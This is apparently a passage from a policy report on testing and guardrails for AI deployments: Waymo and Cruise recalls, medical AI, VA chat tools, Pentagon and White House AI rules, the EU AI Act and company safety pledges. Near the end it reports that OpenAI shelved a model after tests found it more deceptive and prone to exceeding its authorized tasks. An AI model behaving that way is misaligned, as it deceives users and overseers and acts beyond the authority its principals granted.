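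The National Hurricane Center's official forecasts were harder to beat than the US model. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported early scores in which DeepMind's model also beat the official track forecasts. The center's review of the season found that the model did only slightly better, and only at short range. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a model as twice as accurate as the US model, but an official needs to know whether it improves on the forecasts people already receive.

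Scoring each task separately also prevented the mistake of trusting a model on one task because it did well on another. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the centre's physics-based model in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Forecasters can therefore use it to predict where a storm will go and ignore its predictions of how strong the storm will be. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model kept pace with the official intensity forecasts through 6 September 2026, but that a method combining several models did better.

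Even here, evidence accumulates slowly. McNoldy's figures cover 13 storms, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 13 than to the number of forecasts.

### Waymo's safety record and recalls

Waymo's cars had two collisions serious enough to report to police in their first million miles without a driver (Waymo, 2023). The company argued that a fair comparison with human drivers should count only the kinds of crash that people report and allow for differences in roads, traffic and weather.

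By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles. The company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The record is less informative about deaths, since human drivers would cause only about three over that distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

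The figures come from Waymo, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Analysts noted one important limit, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmarks are also for surface streets, according to Waymo, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeways.

California stopped Waymo's robotaxi service on freeways after a series of incidents. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In spring 2026 it reviewed 13 incidents in which its cars entered freeway construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. It restricted freeway driving, issued a recall in June and resumed freeway driving later in the year. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways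 After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered another active closure on 5 November 2026, and the next day one tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other market and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents but was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Whatever evidence Waymo relied on when it resumed had not shown that the problem was solved. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, to return, Waymo must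 prove its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes. That condition would be easier to judge if it required the cars to handle a set number of closures without an error.

Waymo's response to flooding was a better example of withdrawal. After a car drove onto a flooded road in April 2026, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads with a higher risk of flooding, according to its filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It did this four days before deciding on a recall. It also suspended service in the affected city, and TTNews reports that the cars first returned there without customers.

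### How an update made the cars pass school buses

Crash figures can miss a dangerous fault that has not yet caused a crash. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus and moved it.

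Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had a fix by 17 November, 56 days after the first case. Waymo's monitoring worked, but it was not the only check. NHTSA opened an investigation in October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations.

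The fix did not end the violations. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, St-Pierre, 2026).

At least one later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. No software update to the car could have corrected that answer. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers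 are an imperfect baseline.

### Cruise's withdrawal in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, shows the limits of both staging and monitoring. In August 2023 a California commission allowed it to run paid driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco. Eight days later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told it to halve its fleet while officials investigated.

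On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without drivers, and even at the higher rate, such a crash would probably not happen in that distance. A larger pilot would most likely have missed the fault too, but a targeted test of what the car did after hitting someone could have found it.

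The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work. A regulator that relies on a company's monitoring data needs a way to check it, such as direct access to the cars' recordings.

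### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

Early use also exposes faults in medical AI. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Yale and Georgetown reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and devices without reported clinical validation tended to be recalled more often. A recall may concern a device's ordinary software or hardware rather than its AI model, and unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls. But the timing suggests that many devices reached hospitals with faults that more testing could have found.

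A manufacturer that significantly changes its model normally needs a new FDA review. But a 2022 law lets it ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company might promise to retrain a scan reader on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90 percent of tumours in a fixed test. If the company follows the plan, it doesn't need another review for that change.

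A plan that sets the tests and passing standard for a change before the results come in makes updates faster without weakening that safeguard. But whoever writes the plan has to foresee what the change might affect. Waymo's August 2025 release was meant to improve predictions about other road users, and a plan for such a change would have caught the fault involving stopped school buses only if its tests included them.

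### No way to count errors at the VA

VA staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The service therefore had no feedback loop for turning errors into improvements.

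The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in one internal application, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarizing care. The inspectors searched a safety-reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. The system had no category for AI, and the VA could not tell which records staff had written with the help of a chat tool. In the formula above, r was close to zero, so the absence of reports set no useful limit on the error rate.

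A study the inspectors cited suggests there were errors to find. In it, an AI system writing clinical notes fabricated 1.5 percent of its output, and 44 percent of these fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the first figure is a share of sentences, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 20 of these more serious fabrications. The study did not test the VA's tools, and the inspectors did not report that any patient had been harmed.

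The VA was already monitoring a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact AI, so the pilot had to include testing before deployment and continued monitoring. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and did not class them as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work as the scribe. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

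The VA has since agreed to add an AI category to its safety reports and to write rules for clinical use of chat tools, with a target date of April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. By comparison, the number of AI uses the department reported rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024, as Harris (2025) told Congress in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*.

### People who have not agreed to take part

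Staged release is a kind of experiment, and many of its subjects never agreed to it. Children crossing the road near a school, unlike the passengers in a driverless car, have not chosen to take part. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem with buses. Waymo declined and did not explain why, according to CBT News. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California, which led NHTSA to open a separate investigation.

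Defenders of staged release reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to new human drivers, and that elected governments decide who may use the roads. They can also argue that waiting exposes people to risks they did not choose. If Waymo's estimate is right, keeping its cars off the road would have meant 841 more crashes with injuries. This is a strong argument for the service as it now exists, but it was much weaker after the first million miles, when nobody could yet know how the cars would compare with human drivers. It also doesn't explain why Waymo could not avoid a few streets for an hour or two a day.

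US rules for emergency medical research offer a compromise. They let doctors test some treatments on patients who cannot consent, but only if the patients stand to benefit, independent reviewers approve the study, and the researchers consult the community first. The relief agency could follow similar rules by explaining the pilot at public meetings, publishing its stopping rule, giving an outside panel the power to halt the work, and sending an inspector to any family that asks for one.

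An army can't offer civilians near a target anything comparable, because it can't consult them and they gain nothing from the trial. If the army argues that a more accurate aid would spare other civilians, it can test much of that claim by running the aid in shadow mode alongside its own analysts, without striking anything on the aid's advice.

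## How earlier guardrails have held up

The relief agency can publish a rule for stopping its pilot, but a manager still has to follow it after a bad result, perhaps with another storm approaching. This rule is a guardrail, meaning a rule, office or procedure meant to stop or limit a deployment that nobody has shown to be safe enough. Armed forces, civilian agencies and AI companies have set up many guardrails since 2012 but later weakened, postponed or dropped several of them.

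How well a guardrail works depends partly on what triggers it, who is responsible for it, who can waive it and what happens after a breach. The table compares five guardrails on these points.

| Guardrail | Trigger | Who is responsible | Who can waive it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon memo on Responsible AI (2021) | Any Pentagon AI project | The chief AI officer for guidance, each military service or agency for the work | Nobody needs a waiver | Nothing automatic |
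| Pentagon directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (2012, revised 2023) | The start of formal development, and fielding | Three senior officials at each review | The deputy defence secretary, for urgent military need | The weapon should not go ahead |
| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Each agency's chief AI officer | The same officer | The agency must stop using the AI |
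| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act (2024) | Use for a listed purpose, such as deciding on benefits | National regulators | Regulators, in exceptional cases | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause (2023–2026) | A model too capable for the company's safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | No legal penalty |

The Responsible AI memo applies to the army's image aid but can't stop it. Directive 3000.09 can stop a weapon, but the aid probably wouldn't need the directive's reviews because the aid only proposes targets. M-25-21 could stop the relief agency from using the same product, unless the agency's own chief AI officer waived the rule.

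### The Pentagon's principles and the staff to apply them

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses throughout its life. A governable system lets people switch it off when it behaves in ways they did not intend. In May 2021 a memo from the deputy defence secretary added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, on topics such as oversight, requirements and staff. In 2022 the Pentagon divided this work into 64 tasks and assigned them to its offices.

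The Pentagon calls the whole approach Responsible AI. According to GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), one of its stated aims is to get soldiers to adopt systems sooner by earning their trust. The study, published on 14 October, is the best public evidence on whether project teams follow the approach.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the five military services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). It asked an official at each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

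Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Careful teams look for risks, so finding them is not in itself a failing. The four teams that had identified none may be a greater concern, unless their projects had barely started.

Four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring. All ten components had taken at least one step towards meeting the governance tenet. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or started to, and seven had done the same for oversight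 activities.

GAO cautions that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which could explain why an official did not yet know about monitoring. It does less to excuse requirements that ignore the tenets, because teams write requirements at the start and testers later work from them.

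The officials answered between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so their answers don't reflect any changes from the Pentagon's latest push for speed.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for the division that helps project teams apply the tenets, but it had filled only three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). With 378 known uses, that is 126 for each of the three staff members. Pentagon officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts while they restructured the division. The chief AI officer has also moved down the hierarchy, and since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

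A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, had taken priority. During the gap, four components ran into problems that they thought collaboration could have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets how often it must meet, so the meetings could lapse again.

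These findings only partly support the common view that people don't apply a rule unless someone is assigned to help them. Officials in the survey said that more access to experts would help, but the shortage seems to have slowed the work more than it stopped it. The Pentagon had finished 35 of the 64 tasks by April 2026, and every component in the survey had taken some action without much central help.

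The Pentagon has made more progress on its AI strategy than on its AI workforce. After GAO recommended a more complete strategy in 2022, the Pentagon included principles from GAO's accountability framework in its 2023 strategy, and GAO accepted this as meeting the intent of its recommendation. But in September 2025, GAO still listed its recommendations on the AI workforce as open. The Pentagon had not yet fully defined which staff belong to that workforce, and said it needed more money to fully implement the recommendations.

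Czyz also told NPR that the document has weak legal status because it is a memo, not a department instruction. A program manager who ignores it breaks no binding rule. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

The January 2026 strategy kept the term "Responsible AI" but added a quite different requirement to its meaning. According to GAO, the Pentagon is now to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The 2020 principles still call for testing, but a manager who read only the strategy could think that choosing a vendor without usage restrictions was enough to make a project responsible.

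### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 has lasted much longer than most AI policies. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require the weapons they cover to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also require realistic testing, and retesting after software changes. The 2023 revision added the ethical principles and created a working group to support the senior reviewers, but kept the basic procedure.

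The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may have lasted partly because it does not ban them. It lets developers seek permission from named officials, and it exempts many systems from the senior reviews, such as supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against a sudden missile attack. Few programs therefore have a reason to oppose the policy, so its survival is weak evidence that it has prevented accidents. The Pentagon also does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through the reviews.

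In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether he has issued the update, and therefore whether or how the testing rules have changed. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it does not require a public announcement.

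In Nguyen and Horowitz's review of the memorandum, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that people already expected an update and that it makes sense because the technology changes so fast. But the update's value depends on its content. An annual review could add rules for AI agents that did not exist in 2023, and it also gives officials a chance each year to remove a test that has become inconvenient.

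For readiness, the most important part of the new text is how it treats software updates. Under the 2023 version, a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can require another senior review. That rule would keep a unit from simply replacing the model in an autonomous weapon every 30 days. If Hegseth narrows it, testers could lose their main reason to examine each new model before soldiers use it.

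### Minimum practices for civilian agencies

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained over 100 requirements for federal agencies, by GAO's count. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems, although they could ask for more time. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 that April.

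The new memorandum kept much of the old one. It merged the safety and rights categories into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test such systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the staff who use them. They must also provide human oversight, a way to appeal and a chance for users and the public to comment. The budget office dropped a separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and another to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable.

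The change also postponed agencies' deadline by 16 months, to 3 April 2026, so an agency that had hurried to comply in 2024 gained little over one that had waited. If officials expect the next administration to rewrite the rules, it can be sensible to wait and save money, even if the new rules turn out much like the old.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice if applying it would raise overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The relief agency's officer could waive a test two days before a hurricane, when waiting for it could leave families without help. M-25-21 also makes this officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the person who weighs the risk of skipping a test has a reason to want the system in use. Pilots limited in size and length can also go ahead without the full set of practices.

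An agency can avoid the rules without a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The VA did this with its chat tools, although staff used them to draft clinical notes. Outsiders can check such a decision only if they know the system exists. GAO found that the Small Business Administration lacked policies for meeting federal requirements to report its uses of AI, and warned that the gap would limit oversight by Congress and the public, according to FedScoop. The agency agreed to write the policies.

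Compliance since April 2026 is therefore hard to judge from outside. A published list with no waivers could mean that an agency follows every practice, that it has classed few systems as high-impact, or that it has not listed them all. An inspector could find out which is true by picking a few systems from the agency's contracts and asking for their test results.

### The national security memorandum

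The civilian rules don't cover national security systems. Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 for those systems in October 2024, with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum practices for high-impact ones. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance 19 months later.

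EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no equivalent framework and gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights. NSPM-11 does require "rigorous" measures, including testing, but it doesn't say which uses need more testing or forbid any untested use. An army lawyer could have cited the old rule on casualty estimates to stop an untested tool. Under the new wording, the lawyer has a weaker argument because the tool's developers can say their testing was rigorous.

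Other readers view NSPM-11 more favourably. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats it as part of a partial return to caution. Rocco welcomes it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. Horowitz finds more continuity than change, especially in making commanders accountable for how they use AI.

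These readings differ partly because Klare compares the memorandum with the same administration's 2025 policies, which treated most AI rules as obstacles, while EPIC compares it with Biden's framework. Both accounts could be right, in which case the rules in June 2026 were stricter in some respects than a year earlier but less specific than in 2024.

NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy for national security systems by 3 September, which should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The policy could restore a clear duty to test high-impact systems before deployment. But under that qualifier, it could also omit the duty for the systems where delay is least welcome, such as those that help pick targets.

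### Who learns about a waiver

Under one exception in NSPM-11, an agency that needs a company's product can keep a contract it would otherwise have to end, but for no more than a year. The head of the agency must personally report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Agency heads will probably ask more questions than they would if they could leave the report to a deputy.

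The memorandum sets no comparable rule for going ahead without a test. The one-year limit doesn't expressly rule out a renewal. The memorandum also doesn't require agencies to publish their exceptions, so Congress and the public may never learn how often agencies use them.

Making waivers public plausibly leads officials to grant fewer of them, because they expect criticism. People often cite this as a reason to require publicity, but none of the guardrails in the table tests it cleanly, since nobody has compared similar agencies with public and secret waivers. Publicity could also do harm. If the army announced that it had skipped the image aid's test in smoke, an enemy would know to attack in smoke.

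A government could publish how many waivers it grants, which rules they set aside and how long they last, and give Congress the details in secret. The public could then at least see when exceptions had become routine. For example, if an agency ran 50 high-impact systems and waived the pre-deployment test for 40 of them, testing would no longer be its normal practice. A count of waivers by the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board would be useful for the same reason.

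### How much protection a law gives

Of the Biden administration's three main AI documents, the executive order lasted about 15 months, M-24-10 about 12, and National Security Memorandum 25 about 19. Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author, wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules and the memorandum's assurance measures into law to make them a clear commitment. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staff and collaboration.

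Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate committee has approved such rules, but committee approval is an early stage in making a law (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

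The AI Act was already law when the European Union postponed the parts that matter most here. Under the act, anyone who supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, show that it is accurate enough and make human oversight possible. A European relief agency's image aid would probably count as high-risk if it helped decide who gets public assistance. The act exempts military systems.

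The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

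Some delay was reasonable because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. A vendor can't easily prove that its aid is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But the delay also lets more systems onto the market before the duties begin. The act largely exempts those systems until their makers change the design significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2030.

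American laws have also had limited effect. A 2020 act gave the White House budget office until September 2021 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The office had still not done so when GAO reviewed the government's AI work in late 2023, and it issued the guidance, M-24-10, about two and a half years late. The law that created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, kept it open in 2025 but did not prevent it from losing most of its staff.

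Directive 3000.09, on the other hand, is only a policy, and it has outlasted three changes of president. So a guardrail can last without being a law, and making it a law doesn't ensure that people apply it. The main advantage of a law is that officials can't remove it alone. The European delay needed votes by the European Parliament and national governments, and Hegseth's board cannot waive the operational tests that Congress requires. A legislature that wants to protect testing should probably also specify who does the testing, how they are funded and what happens if they miss a deadline.

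### What companies promise

AI companies can set and drop their own guardrails much faster than a legislature can. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releasing its models if they became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organizers of a public statement in November cited that decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

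A serious argument for dropping such a promise is that if one careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals may develop the same dangerous abilities with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. Anyone who relied on the promise was relying on the company to keep it at a competitive loss, when it had the strongest reason to change its mind.

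Seven months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

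This is good evidence that a voluntary test can stop a release under commercial pressure. But OpenAI gave up much less than Anthropic had promised to. It skipped one version and was selling another within about two months, whereas a pause in training could have lasted until someone solved a hard research problem. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back, because customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

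In both cases the company chose the standard, judged the result and could change its mind. An agency should therefore be cautious about citing a vendor's release policy in a safety case. Even if the policy prevented the release of a bad model last year, the agency has no assurance that it will do so again unless the contract requires the vendor to follow it.

### When removing a guardrail is right

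Some earlier guardrails should be removed. NSPM-11 blames "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations for slowing AI adoption. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents faster adoption as a response to surging demand. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's thin testing, accept that many of its barriers had to be removed.

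A check can delay a useful system without making it safer, for example if a second office reads the same test report as the first and asks the same questions. Suppose the second review takes 30 days and catches 2 percent of serious faults. If the system has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cancel out 500 days of use, as in the earlier example of a delayed launch, the review prevents harm worth only one day of use. The agency should drop it and could use the time for a test with real users.

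Merging the safety and rights categories in M-25-21 may have been a useful simplification of this kind. The old ban on untested casualty estimates is much harder to call needless delay, because a wrong estimate can lead a commander to approve a strike that kills many more people than expected. Removing the ban would do little harm if another rule requires the same test, but an official who defends the removal should be able to name that rule.

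The evidence so far does not settle whether the defenders or the critics of Responsible AI are right. GAO examined whether officials followed the tenets, but not whether doing so prevented errors or how many days it took. An agency could easily collect this information by recording, for each required check, how long it took, which faults it found and whether anyone changed the system as a result. After a year, it could remove the checks that had found nothing important, except those aimed at rare disasters, which may be worth keeping even if they find nothing for many years.

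Guardrails may also lose support when they don't help the people who have to follow them. The Pentagon tried to avoid this by presenting Responsible AI as a way to build trust and adopt AI sooner, but it did not always provide what teams needed to put it into practice. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps official told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. For teams working on those systems, the tenets meant extra work without the software that would have made it easier. Even so, officials in the survey wanted more expert help, which suggests that the approach had lost more support among the Pentagon's leaders than among the people building the systems.

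The change in the civilian rules fits the same pattern. The budget office kept the requirements for testing, monitoring and staff training, which help an agency find out whether a product works. It dropped the requirements to address discrimination and let people opt out, which mainly help people outside the agency. But the Trump administration also opposed many federal measures against discrimination on principle, so the choice may have had little to do with what was useful to agencies.

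If usefulness does matter, the people an error would hurt most are in a weak position, because they are rarely the users. A family that the relief agency wrongly passes over can appeal under M-25-21 if the agency has classed its image tool as high-impact. Civilians near a target in another country cannot appeal, and they cannot vote for the legislators who could give them that right.
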